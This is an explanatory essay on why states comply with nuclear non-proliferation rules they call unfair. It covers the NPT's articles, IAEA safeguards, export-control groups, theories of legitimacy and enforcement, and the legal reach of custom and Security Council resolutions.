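# Compliance with non-proliferation rules by states that reject them as unfair

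## The rules, the states that object to them, and what they object to

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It has 191 member states, according to *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, a United Nations press release of May 2026. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may hold nuclear weapons under the treaty. The others promised never to acquire any. Two other sets of rules support the treaty: inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and export controls agreed by groups of supplier countries. Many governments call parts of this system discriminatory, either because the rules give states different rights and duties or because powerful states enforce them against some countries and not others.

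A government's opinion of the rules is a poor guide to whether it follows them. India denounced the NPT for decades, and Tannenwald notes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that Indian leaders gave the treaty's discrimination as a reason for staying out and building their own arsenal. Yet India has largely avoided passing its nuclear technology to other countries, which is the main requirement for states that have such technology. Iraq joined the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons but ran a secret weapons programme while a member. The two cases raise the questions of whether rules can bind a state that thinks them unfair, and how much its opinion matters compared with its interests, outside pressure and suppliers' refusal to sell.

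### The bargain, article by article

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *The NPT at 50* (Kutchesfahani, 2018) traces the treaty that addressed this fear from an Irish initiative of 1959 to the final text of July 1968. The treaty has eleven articles, five of which set out the bargain (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

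Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any other state make them. Under Article II, all other parties undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. It also introduces export control by barring every party from supplying these states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless safeguards will cover the material.

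Articles IV and VI set out what states without nuclear weapons receive in the exchange. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy without discrimination, and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits each party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, names no inspector and attaches no penalty. The drafters knowingly left out firmer obligations. Kutchesfahani recounts that India and Sweden wanted to tie non-proliferation to measures such as a freeze on weapons production, and that Romania wanted a duty to adopt specific disarmament measures. Washington and Moscow would accept neither, so Mexico proposed the good-faith formula.

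Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, qualifies, but India, which first tested in 1974, does not and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has done so, though Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October 2026 that Iran's parliament had put withdrawal on its agenda. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which its members were to decide on an extension. In 1995 they made it permanent, which also made the division between the two classes of state permanent unless the disarmament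 negotiations required by Article VI succeed.

### Inspectors and suppliers

Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declaration using site visits, seals and measuring equipment. According to the IAEA, the aim of its comprehensive agreements is to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The IAEA reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force that year, covering all their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on items that each government has listed jointly with the IAEA. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards.

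An audit of declared material will miss a secret plant, as inspectors discovered in Iraq after the 1991 war. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 137 had an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these 137 states. For most other states, it could conclude only that the material the government had declared was in peaceful use.

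The supplier groups restrict what countries may buy. The oldest of the four main ones is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes how seven exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India tested a device with plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. The group now has 48 members. Each government writes the group's guidelines, which are not law, into its own export rules and decides on its own licences. A member considering a sale that another member has refused consults that member first, so that a buyer cannot shop around. Since 1992 the members have required buyers that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards on their whole nuclear programme. In the same year, after Iraq had diverted ordinary industrial imports to its bomb project, they added a list of dual-use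 goods such as certain valves, pumps and lasers.

Three other groups follow the same pattern for other weapons. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers goods that could help make chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1996, covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use technology, and has recently hosted talks on semiconductors. All four groups are informal and decide by consensus, so any one member can block a change. According to the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Russia has vetoed additions to the control lists in three of them. Many non-member countries also copy the lists into national law, partly to comply with a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that requires every state to have effective export controls.

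### Four complaints

The objections come mostly, though not only, from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mainly developing countries. They concern separate issues, and resolving one would not resolve the others, although states often group them together as "double standards" or "nuclear apartheid".

The oldest objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it gives states unequal rights. In 1968 Argentina's ambassador to the UN, José María Ruda, called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Safeguards are one example. Canada and Germany, which few people suspect of wanting a bomb, must place all their nuclear material under inspection. The nuclear-weapon states choose what to offer for inspection, and, as Tannenwald points out, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only a tiny fraction of their facilities. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons apply the same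 bans to every party.

Some states accept that the inequality was part of the deal but object that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of it. At the 2000 review conference, a meeting the parties hold every five years, the nuclear-weapon states agreed to "thirteen steps" towards disarmament. At the next one, in 2005, the United States and others would not acknowledge any obligation to take them. This resistance continued in 2026, when the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, worked together to strike specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). That conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, although the immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran.

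The armed states can point to large cuts. Kutchesfahani puts the world total at about 64,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War, and Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens* (2026), citing SIPRI, gives 12,187 for January 2026. SIPRI also reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising the weapons they keep. Tannenwald's reading seems right: the unarmed states object less to the number of warheads that remain than to the lack of any clear intention to eliminate them. They had expected the division between armed and unarmed states to be temporary, and it now looks permanent to them.

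Some states object to the procedure for making the rules because it excludes them. Harald Müller, writing for the Hiroshima Report as director of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, lists among the sources of conflict the "exporter clubs" that make trade rules without the developing countries that must follow them. The Additional Protocol, for example, is voluntary, and Müller describes how the dispute between the West and the non-aligned states has blocked attempts to make it compulsory for treaty members. But the NSG lists it among the conditions for buying enrichment or reprocessing equipment. A non-aligned country outside the group that wants to buy this equipment therefore faces a requirement that its own bloc has refused to accept as a treaty obligation.

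China has taken this complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions against "undue restrictions" on peaceful technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. China has also been a member of the NSG since 2004 and, as SIPRI observes, has used its own export controls to retaliate and coerce. Reitmann answers that two UN reviews in 2022 contained no evidence that export controls needlessly hinder peaceful trade, and that the European Union blocks only 0.04% of its exports on such grounds. This is a fair reply to the charge of economic harm, although a share of all exports is a poor measure of the effect on nuclear trade, or of sales that nobody bothered to propose. The reply does not address who gets to make the rules.

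Selective enforcement is the complaint that has most embittered recent diplomacy. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the NSG exempted India from its rule on full safeguards. *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, describes how this looked to other governments: India, outside the treaty and openly armed, gained access to nuclear trade, while Iran, inside the treaty and under heavy inspection, faced sanctions. The cases differ somewhat, because India had broken no treaty, having signed none, while the IAEA had found nearly two decades of safeguards violations in Iran. But defending the unequal treatment this way implies that a state may do better by never joining. Allies of the United States complain too. South Korea wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and resented American opposition all the more because Japan does both with American consent.

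Some critics of arms control dismiss complaints of unfairness as a pretext, and Tannenwald quotes one who called them "a cynical rationalization" for acquiring dangerous capabilities. She replies that states with no interest in nuclear weapons make the same complaints, which is good evidence that many are sincere. It is harder to establish whether the complaints change how states behave. Her examples are mostly of states that decline new obligations, such as stricter inspections, while still meeting their existing ones, and she accepts that security and commercial interests may also explain some of the reluctance.

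### The case for an unequal treaty

Defenders of the NPT say that states without nuclear weapons are among its main beneficiaries. Miller and colleagues describe this view, which treats the treaty as a global public good. They report the argument that a state without nuclear weapons has most to fear from a neighbour that acquires them, and can give up its own option more safely if the neighbour has done the same under inspection. On this argument, limiting the number of nuclear-armed states serves Egypt or Indonesia even if the five nuclear-weapon states never disarm, because the alternative is a world with twenty or thirty nuclear arsenals, some of them in neighbouring countries.

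Switzerland behaved much as the argument would predict. It signed in 1969, announced that it would wait for others to ratify, and ratified in 1977, when 99 states had done so. Kutchesfahani credits the norm against proliferation with dissuading the Swiss from a weapons programme, and adds that only nine states have nuclear weapons although more than 50 could have pursued them. Müller similarly points out in *Between Power and Justice* that far more states have begun weapons work and stopped than there are nuclear-weapon states. These counts don't separate the treaty's effect from the effects of alliances, cost or lack of interest. The defence also doesn't answer the complaints, since a bargain can leave everyone better off and still divide the gains unfairly. Müller calls the regime an amazing success but says in the same abstract that the refusal to disarm destroys its legitimacy.

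### Legitimacy, compliance and effectiveness

Arguments about the NPT often confuse perceived legitimacy, compliance and effectiveness. *Perceived legitimacy* is a state's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed, apart from any reward or penalty. Tannenwald uses nearly the same definition but treats fairness as an essential part of it. However, a government may think a rule unfair and still think itself bound by it, as people do with taxes. *Compliance* is behaviour that conforms to the rule, whatever the reason. *Effectiveness* is how much the rule changes behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it.

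Fiji fully complies with Article II of the NPT, under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons. It has a simplified IAEA agreement meant for states with little or no nuclear material, and there is no reason to think it would have built a bomb without the treaty. Article II therefore has almost no effect on what Fiji does. Neither Fiji's compliance nor the article's small effect shows whether Fijian officials think the treaty is fair.

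The table below sorts four states by public position and conduct. Because a government's beliefs can't be observed directly, "accepts" means only that it joined the NPT and did not make unfairness its reason for resisting the rules. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement with Washington, and Rasheed reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that it has received the agency's highest assurance for a fourth year. Egypt has forgone nuclear weapons, but its diplomats speak of resentment and double standards. North Korea broke its safeguards agreement while a member of the NPT, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. India does not fit neatly into any cell. It was never bound by Article II of the NPT, so it could not violate it. On exports alone, it would be in the same cell as Egypt because it has agreed to follow the NSG's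 guidelines.

| | Keeps the rules | Breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the rules** | United Arab Emirates | Iraq (before 1991) |
| **Rejects the rules as unfair** | Egypt | North Korea |

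## Theories of why a state would obey a rule it thinks unjust

If Egypt keeps rules it resents and North Korea broke them, something besides resentment must determine whether a state complies. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, a judgement that obeying is in one's interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and deserves obedience. Realist scholars of international relations stress fear, and liberal institutionalists stress interest. Hurd objects that both schools usually assume belief in legitimacy plays no role, without testing whether it does.

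### Fear, interest and belief

If a state obeys out of fear, the content of the rule hardly matters, because the rule only marks which acts will be punished. Hurd would expect a system that rests on fear to spend heavily on surveillance and to get poor compliance wherever nobody is watching. Self-interest also involves weighing gains and losses, but a coerced state ends up worse off than it was before the threat, whereas a self-interested state takes the best option open to it. In the nuclear case, sanctions and air strikes work through fear, while reactor fuel, foreign engineers and a neighbour's matching promise work through self-interest. A state that complies only out of self-interest keeps reassessing its gains and losses, and will leave when another course serves it better.

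A state that complies out of belief, as Hurd describes it, has absorbed the rule into its own idea of what it wants and no longer asks whether to comply. His main example is the rule against taking over other countries. Canada could not hold off an American invasion whatever it spent on defence, and many other borders have no real defences either, yet few states disappear by conquest. He argues that foreign ministries almost never consider rejecting the rule, and he infers that neither fear nor calculation can explain most of states' respect for borders.

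Hurd holds that the belief that a rule ought to be obeyed may rest on what the rule requires, or on the procedure or body that produced it. A government might therefore dislike the NPT's two classes of member and still feel bound because its predecessor signed the treaty and its parliament ratified it. Thomas (2013) likewise separates legal, moral and social legitimacy, so a treaty can be valid law and widely accepted but morally poor. Hurd also notes that conviction can lead someone to break a law because it conflicts with a belief they hold more strongly.

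Thomas Franck, an international lawyer on whose work Hurd draws, asked why some rules pull states towards compliance more than others when no world government enforces any of them. He identified four properties that strengthen this pull: a text clear enough for a state to know what it must do, a recognised pedigree, consistent application to like cases, and a proper connection to the wider rules by which states make law. The NPT meets these standards unevenly. Article II, the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, is about as clear as treaty language gets, but Article VI, the promise to negotiate on disarmament, is so vague that a nuclear-weapon state can nearly always claim to be keeping it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India also made the application of non-proliferation rules less consistent. States without nuclear weapons may therefore feel most firmly bound by Article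 II, the half of the bargain they like least.

### Two readings of a good record

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, also international lawyers, argued in 1993 that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' lack of means to do what they promised, and the time that large changes take. They therefore favoured clarifying the rule and helping the state comply, and considered sanctions largely irrelevant. This account suits some nuclear duties, such as writing export-control laws, since a poor country that has not yet done so probably isn't defying anyone. It doesn't suit Iraq's secret weapons programme, because Iraq understood its promise and could have kept it by not pursuing weapons.

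Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accept that compliance is high and that states have achieved it with little enforcement, but they reject the inference that enforcement is unimportant. States choose which treaties to write and join, and most treaties require only a modest change from what the members would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore show only that the rule requires little. When a treaty requires more, members gain more by cheating, and Downs and his co-authors expect that only a stronger threat of punishment will make them comply.

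The NPT requires very different things of different members, so both pairs of claims may be true of it. Fiji gave up nothing by signing, while Iraq, which had a weapons programme and hostile neighbours, would have given up a good deal by complying. A compliance rate for all 191 members combines both kinds of case, so it doesn't show how often states comply when they have the most to give up. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the NPT's prospects in a world of several great powers, draws a similar lesson from research on environmental treaties, where enforcement matters more if states have strong incentives to cheat. Some states have a very strong incentive to cheat on the NPT because their governments expect nuclear weapons to guarantee survival.

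### A worked example

A simple inequality puts these motives side by side. A state complies if

B < pC + G + L

B is what the state gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance of punishment, and C is the severity of that punishment. G stands for the benefits of membership, and L for the state's reluctance to break a rule it sees as rightful. The term pC follows the ordinary logic of deterrence, which Hurd also describes, by multiplying a penalty's severity by its likelihood. The model is illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real government, and the units are arbitrary.

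Take a state with B = 10, C = 15 and G = 3.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Reluctance (L) | pC + G + L | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | Complies |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 | Breaks the rule |
| 0.7 | 2 | 10.5 + 3 + 2 = 15.5 | Complies |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10.5 + 3 + 0 = 13.5 | Complies |
| 0.7 | −4 | 10.5 + 3 − 4 = 9.5 | Breaks the rule |

Legitimacy affects compliance only in marginal cases. When p is 0.4, a reluctance of 2 changes the outcome only for states whose gain from cheating lies between 9 and 11. A state that would gain 5 complies even if it feels no obligation, while a state that would gain 30 breaks the rule even if it feels one. There may be few states in that range, but they could include the ones that matter most to their neighbours.

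Legitimacy also reduces the enforcement needed to secure compliance. The state in the example complies when the chance of punishment is above 33% if L is 2, but the chance has to be above 47% if L is zero. Raising it that far takes more inspectors, better intelligence and more willingness to impose sanctions. Hurd argues more generally that building legitimacy requires more from the powerful than coercion does at first, but reduces the policing they have to do later.

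Resentment can instead make a state less likely to comply. If a government finds the rule insulting, L may be negative, as in the last row of the table, where the state breaks the rule despite a 70% chance of punishment. Resentment may also raise B, for instance by making defiance of the great powers a way to win votes at home. Coercion can itself cause resentment, and Hurd cites studies of large organisations in which it did so even while it secured compliance. Suppose the enforcers raise p from 0.4 to 0.5, which adds 1.5 to the right-hand side, but the pressure lowers L from 2 to −1. The total falls from 11 to 9.5, and a state that was complying stops.

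States do not all face the same p. Kaplow (2015) observes that punishing states nearly always have discretion over whether to enforce the nuclear rules. He argues that they consider a violator's policy preferences to judge whether punishment would change its behaviour and how much harm the violation would do if it continued. Selective enforcement therefore affects the inequality in two ways. A favoured state faces a lower p, and other states that notice this may come to think less of the rule.

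Hurd's account of belief also poses a problem for the formula. A state that has fully absorbed the rule doesn't want the bomb, so its belief has already lowered B, rather than adding a scruple of 2 to weigh against a gain of 10. The inequality better describes a government that complies with misgivings than one that never considers cheating.

### Great powers as enforcers

Some state has to punish violators and bear the burden of doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, start from two familiar accounts of how the rules came about. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that states joined voluntarily because each preferred a world with few nuclear powers to a world with many. In the other, the United States and the Soviet Union acted as a cartel and forced other states to forgo nuclear weapons. Using a game-theoretic model, Coe and Vaynman argue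 that each account is incomplete without the other. A few states want the bomb whatever the rest do, and if they get it, the bargain loses its value for everybody. The superpowers have to coerce those few, and have the resources to do so only if most other states comply voluntarily.

Each superpower also needed the other's cooperation, because it would lose out if it restrained its allies while the other let its own allies arm. They therefore colluded, each keeping its clients in line on the understanding that the other would too. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, report that the superpowers did this to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid exploitation by each other. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to collude to the behaviour of newly nuclear allies, with France making trouble inside NATO and China quarrelling with Moscow. They find support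 for the theory in a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. They also conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

On this account, a state can think the NPT is unfair and still comply, either because it fears its patron or because it fears a nuclear-armed neighbour more than it dislikes the terms. Enforcement against other states is part of what it gets from membership, so its reason to comply depends partly on how likely the rules are to be enforced against its rivals. Unfairness would matter mainly if it made so many willing members unwilling that the superpowers no longer had the resources to police them.

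The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the forum's reviewers, doubts the explanation of why the superpowers began to collude. He thinks that Moscow worried about Germany far more than about China, and that the decisive change was strategic parity, because once each superpower could devastate the other, both had to stabilise Europe. If he is right, the collusion grew out of a particular balance of power and might not outlast it. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks what will happen if the United States can't or won't keep supporting the arrangement, and whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union did.

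The signs since then are poor. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia, and says their competition is eroding the cooperation on which the regime rested. *Durable institution under fire?* lists four supports of the NPT: wide membership, the ability to adapt, enforcement and fairness. The article expects a world of several great powers to strain the first three, but such a world might improve fairness by giving smaller states more bargaining power. Weaker enforcement would also change which states legitimacy can sway. In the worked example, lowering p from 0.4 to 0.2 shifts the range of B in which beliefs decide the outcome from 9–11 to 6–8. If far more states have a small motive to cheat than a large one, beliefs would then decide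 more cases.

### The justice hypothesis

Coe and Vaynman's theory allows an unfair regime to last as long as the great powers back it. Many liberal writers on international order have held the opposite. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Is Distributive Justice a Necessary Condition for a High Level of Regime Robustness?*, put their view into a form that evidence could refute. The justice hypothesis is that a regime can be highly robust only if it distributes benefits and burdens fairly among its members. By "regime" they mean the principles, norms, rules and procedures that govern an area of international relations, and by "robust" they mean able to absorb shocks from outside. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

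1. A sense of justice, and not self-interest alone, partly drives what states do.
2. A state that thinks a regime denies it its due resents the regime, and is less willing to put up with other members' gains.
3. An outside shock makes cooperation less attractive, and a resentful member then has little loyalty to hold it in place.
4. Neither force nor self-interest can make up for the missing loyalty for long.
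5. So no unfair regime is highly robust.

The claim that nothing can make up for missing loyalty makes fairness necessary rather than just helpful, but it is also the claim with the least support. Hasenclever and his co-authors cite the political scientist Oran Young, who thought it virtually impossible to sustain high compliance through coercion, but they don't argue the point themselves. They do defend treating the hypothesis as strict. They say that calling justice a necessary condition is a deliberately bold claim, and that weakening it to "unfair regimes usually do badly" would defeat its purpose.

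In principle, a single regime that is clearly unfair and clearly robust would refute the hypothesis that regimes are highly robust only if they are fair. Fair regimes that last, and unfair ones that fail, support the hypothesis without proving it. A fair regime that collapses is no evidence either way, because the hypothesis makes fairness necessary, not sufficient. Hasenclever and colleagues therefore recommend examining the most likely counterexamples first. Faced with a counterexample, supporters of the hypothesis could still attribute it to measurement error. They could also limit the hypothesis to subjects such as trade and the environment, on the ground that in security matters powerful states care enough to enforce unfair terms.

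Hasenclever and colleagues had the nuclear regime in mind as the counterexample. In the early 1990s the Soviet Union broke up and left three more states with nuclear weapons on their soil, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme, and North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The other members responded in 1995 by making the treaty permanent. On their scale, a regime is highly robust if both its core principles and its level of compliance stay intact after a shock, moderately robust if only one does, and weakly robust if neither does. The nuclear regime seemed to belong near the top of this scale.

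The non-proliferation regime also seemed unfair. The nuclear-weapon states cared most about inspections and export controls, and the rules on these steadily became stricter and more precise. The promises that other members cared most about, on civilian nuclear help and disarmament, stayed general. Hasenclever and his co-authors concluded that the regime was unjust by its own standards. They called their case study sketchy and claimed only that the regime was an anomaly that defenders of the hypothesis would have to explain.

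### Measuring justice and robustness

The paper judges a regime "by its own standards", meaning by whether its detailed rules carry out all parts of the original bargain evenly. It avoids philosophers' theories of justice on the grounds that a state resents only what it regards as unjust itself, and that governments probably share no general idea of international justice. This sets a low bar, and a regime that fails it would probably fail a more demanding test too. But the test relies on reading the rules rather than asking member states whether they find them unfair. It covers the complaint that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain, but not Argentina's complaint of 1968 that the bargain was unequal from the start, because it exempts the bargain itself from criticism. It also gives little weight to the safety that a state gains when its neighbours renounce the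 bomb. A government that counted this benefit could feel cheated over disarmament and still think the treaty fair enough on the whole.

Even if fairness perfectly predicted which regimes survive, that would not show why they do. An earlier research design, *Justice, Equality, and the Robustness of International Regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), separated two reasons why an even distribution might stabilise a regime. Members may value equity for its own sake, or they may simply be calculating, in which case roughly equal gains would keep a regime stable even if no one cared about justice. The later paper notes a related argument by Joseph Grieco that states distrust one another and fear lopsided gains.

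Robustness is no easier to measure, because it shows only when a shock arrives, so a regime that has never faced one can't be ranked against one that has. The 1996 paper counts an event as an outside shock only if it has no logical or causal connection with the regime. The Soviet collapse qualifies, but Iraq's hidden programme and North Korea's notice of withdrawal do not clearly qualify, since one breached the NPT and the other was an attempt to leave it. The argument of Downs and colleagues also applies here. Most members had no weapons programme in 1991 and no new reason to start one, so their continued compliance through the shock is weak evidence of the regime's strength.

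The hypothesis also sets no deadline, so a defender can say the collapse is still coming. Hasenclever and his co-authors allowed that injustice might threaten the regime in the long run. In the 26 years since they wrote, only North Korea has left. That record makes the strict hypothesis hard to believe, but it counts much less against the weaker claim that fairness helps. In the worked example, the strict version implies that no amount of pC and G can replace a missing L. The NPT's survival suggests that they can, but it doesn't show how much a positive L would add.

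### Evidence that would isolate belief

Counting compliant states can't show whether they believe in the rule, and Hurd finds each alternative imperfect. Leaders' stated reasons are suspect, because some want to look law-abiding and others want to look hard-headed. Excuses can be more revealing, since a government that insists its enrichment plant is within the rules concedes that it should justify itself under them, but this may be lip service. States that defend an institution under threat may do so because they believe in it or because it serves their interests. The remaining method is elimination, which Hurd uses for borders. It works out how states would act out of fear and how they would act out of self-interest, then checks each prediction against the facts.

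Applying the process of elimination to the nuclear rules requires a state with something real to gain from a bomb, the ability to build one, a good chance of escaping detection or punishment, and little to lose by leaving the treaty. If such a state complied anyway, belief would be the most likely explanation. Fiji does not meet these conditions. Neither does a country under American protection, because the alliance both reduces its need for a bomb and gives it something to lose.

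Changes over time offer another way to test whether legitimacy affects compliance. The ideal event would change how fair the rules look without changing any other incentive. Violations by other members are a poor test, since a state may give up on the rules after others cheat simply because the rules no longer protect it, even if its view of what is right has not changed. Kaplow (2014) argues that a regime's record of compliance affects later compliance wherever members depend on reciprocity, and finds strong support for this in data on nuclear violations. The American refusal in 2005 to acknowledge the disarmament steps agreed in 2000 comes closer to the ideal, because it broke faith with the states without nuclear weapons but gave none of their neighbours a bomb. If states with unchanged security and trade became less compliant afterwards, and more so the more they had cared about disarmament,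 that would point to legitimacy as a cause.

Private records may be the best evidence of why a state complies. Officials who comply out of fear should be discussing sanctions, and those who comply out of interest should be repeatedly weighing the advantages and disadvantages. Officials who believe the rule is legitimate should seldom discuss breaking it. But habit could also explain why they seldom discuss it, and Thomas treats habit as distinct from legitimacy. The most revealing document would be the minutes of a meeting with no foreign audience, at which officials rejected a proposed weapons programme because the country had given its word, even though their calculations favoured it.

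## Whether the law binds a state that never agreed

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so it does not bind them. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that such a state takes on a duty only by expressly accepting it in writing. India's nuclear tests therefore broke no obligation under the NPT, regardless of how many other states had joined by then.

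The same rule protects the nuclear-weapon states. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. The United States, Britain and France declared that they would never sign it, as Pretorius and Sauer (2022) recount in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* The ban treaty therefore does not bind them, just as the NPT does not bind India.

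### Custom and the persistent objector

Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. A rule becomes customary when states in general follow it because they believe the law requires it. A state that objects clearly while the rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is exempt. The International Court of Justice relied on this idea in 1951, when it said that a ten-mile limit on closing off bays did not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. The UN's International Law Commission restated the doctrine in 2018, but left aside peremptory norms such as the ban on genocide. Most lawyers think a state cannot exempt itself from those norms by objecting.

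Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law now forbids states in general to acquire nuclear weapons. Those who think it does can point to the NPT's nearly universal membership, the Security Council's statements that proliferation threatens peace, and the wide condemnation of North Korea's tests. The case against such a rule is stronger. An NPT member that goes without nuclear weapons is keeping its promise, so its restraint is little evidence of what it thinks the law would require without that promise. The World Court reasoned this way in 1969 about a treaty on the continental shelf. In Nicaragua v. United States in 1986, it held that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule, by treaty or otherwise.

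Supporters of a customary ban would also have to explain why it exempts five states, since the 1967 cut-off date makes sense only as a term of the NPT. And if custom already banned nuclear weapons, leaving the treaty would not free a state to build them, because under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty it has independently of that treaty. Yet governments that worry about withdrawal treat it as the loss of a legal barrier.

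Even if a general ban had formed, India would have a good claim to exemption. V. K. Nambiar, India's ambassador to the UN, wrote in April 2004 that his country could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. Israel's claim would be weaker, because an objection has to be public to count and Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states use the same defence. When the ban treaty's supporters adopted it in 2017, the United States, Britain and France jointly announced that they would reject any claim that it contributed to customary law.

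### What the Security Council can require

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. India, Pakistan and Israel accepted this when they joined, so a Council decision can bind them without any further signature. But they gave this consent decades ago, to a body in which the states they complain about have special rights. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

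Whether a Security Council resolution is binding depends on its wording. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and in June the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and demanded that there be no more. It also called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons, urged them to join the NPT, and encouraged other states not to export anything that would help their programmes. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace and allows sanctions. The resolution could still be binding, because the World Court held in 1971 that decisions outside Chapter VII can bind states if the Council intended them to. The case is strongest for the demand to stop testing, whereas "urges" and "encourages" express requests. The resolution set no penalty, and neither country disarmed or joined the NPT. Neither has tested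 since, but India had announced its own moratorium before the vote. Because the Council had only encouraged restraint on exports, the Nuclear Suppliers Group could exempt India from its export rules ten years later without breaking a binding decision.

In April 2004 the Council went much further in *Resolution 1540*. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains in a briefing paper that the Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII because it had declared proliferation a threat to peace. Every state must refuse support to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and smugglers, that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass laws against their activities. States must also account for and guard the relevant materials, and have export controls that cover transit, re-export, financing and the final user, with penalties for breaking them.

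The sponsors wanted to close a real gap. The existing treaties mainly addressed the spread of weapons between states and, as SIPRI notes in its 2007 yearbook, were mostly not equipped to deal with private networks. Pakistan had just broken up one such network involving its own nationals. But the resolution does not forbid a state to build its own bomb, and under its fifth paragraph it does not change any state's rights or duties under the NPT, so India and Pakistan could comply in full and keep their arsenals.

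The strongest objections concerned the Council's authority. Sanctions usually respond to a particular crisis, whereas this resolution set general rules for every country, with no end date. *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, the UN's summary of a debate held six days before the vote, reports that Pakistan doubted the Council had any right to prescribe national legislation. South Africa's representative called such an assumption of authority unjust and unsustainable. India worried about the balance of power between the Council and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Iran's delegate, Danesh-Yazdi, argued that the Charter had not empowered the Council to act as a "global legislature".

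Britain replied that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that treaty negotiations might take too long or fail. It added that the text authorised no enforcement action, which would need a new decision. France argued that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own penalties and practical measures. Spain, another sponsor, acknowledged that the Council was legislating for the whole world, and concluded that it should therefore act by consensus. The sponsors made some concessions, dropping a reference to interdiction at China's request and adding one to disarmament in the preamble. The Council then adopted the resolution unanimously, with Pakistan voting in favour.

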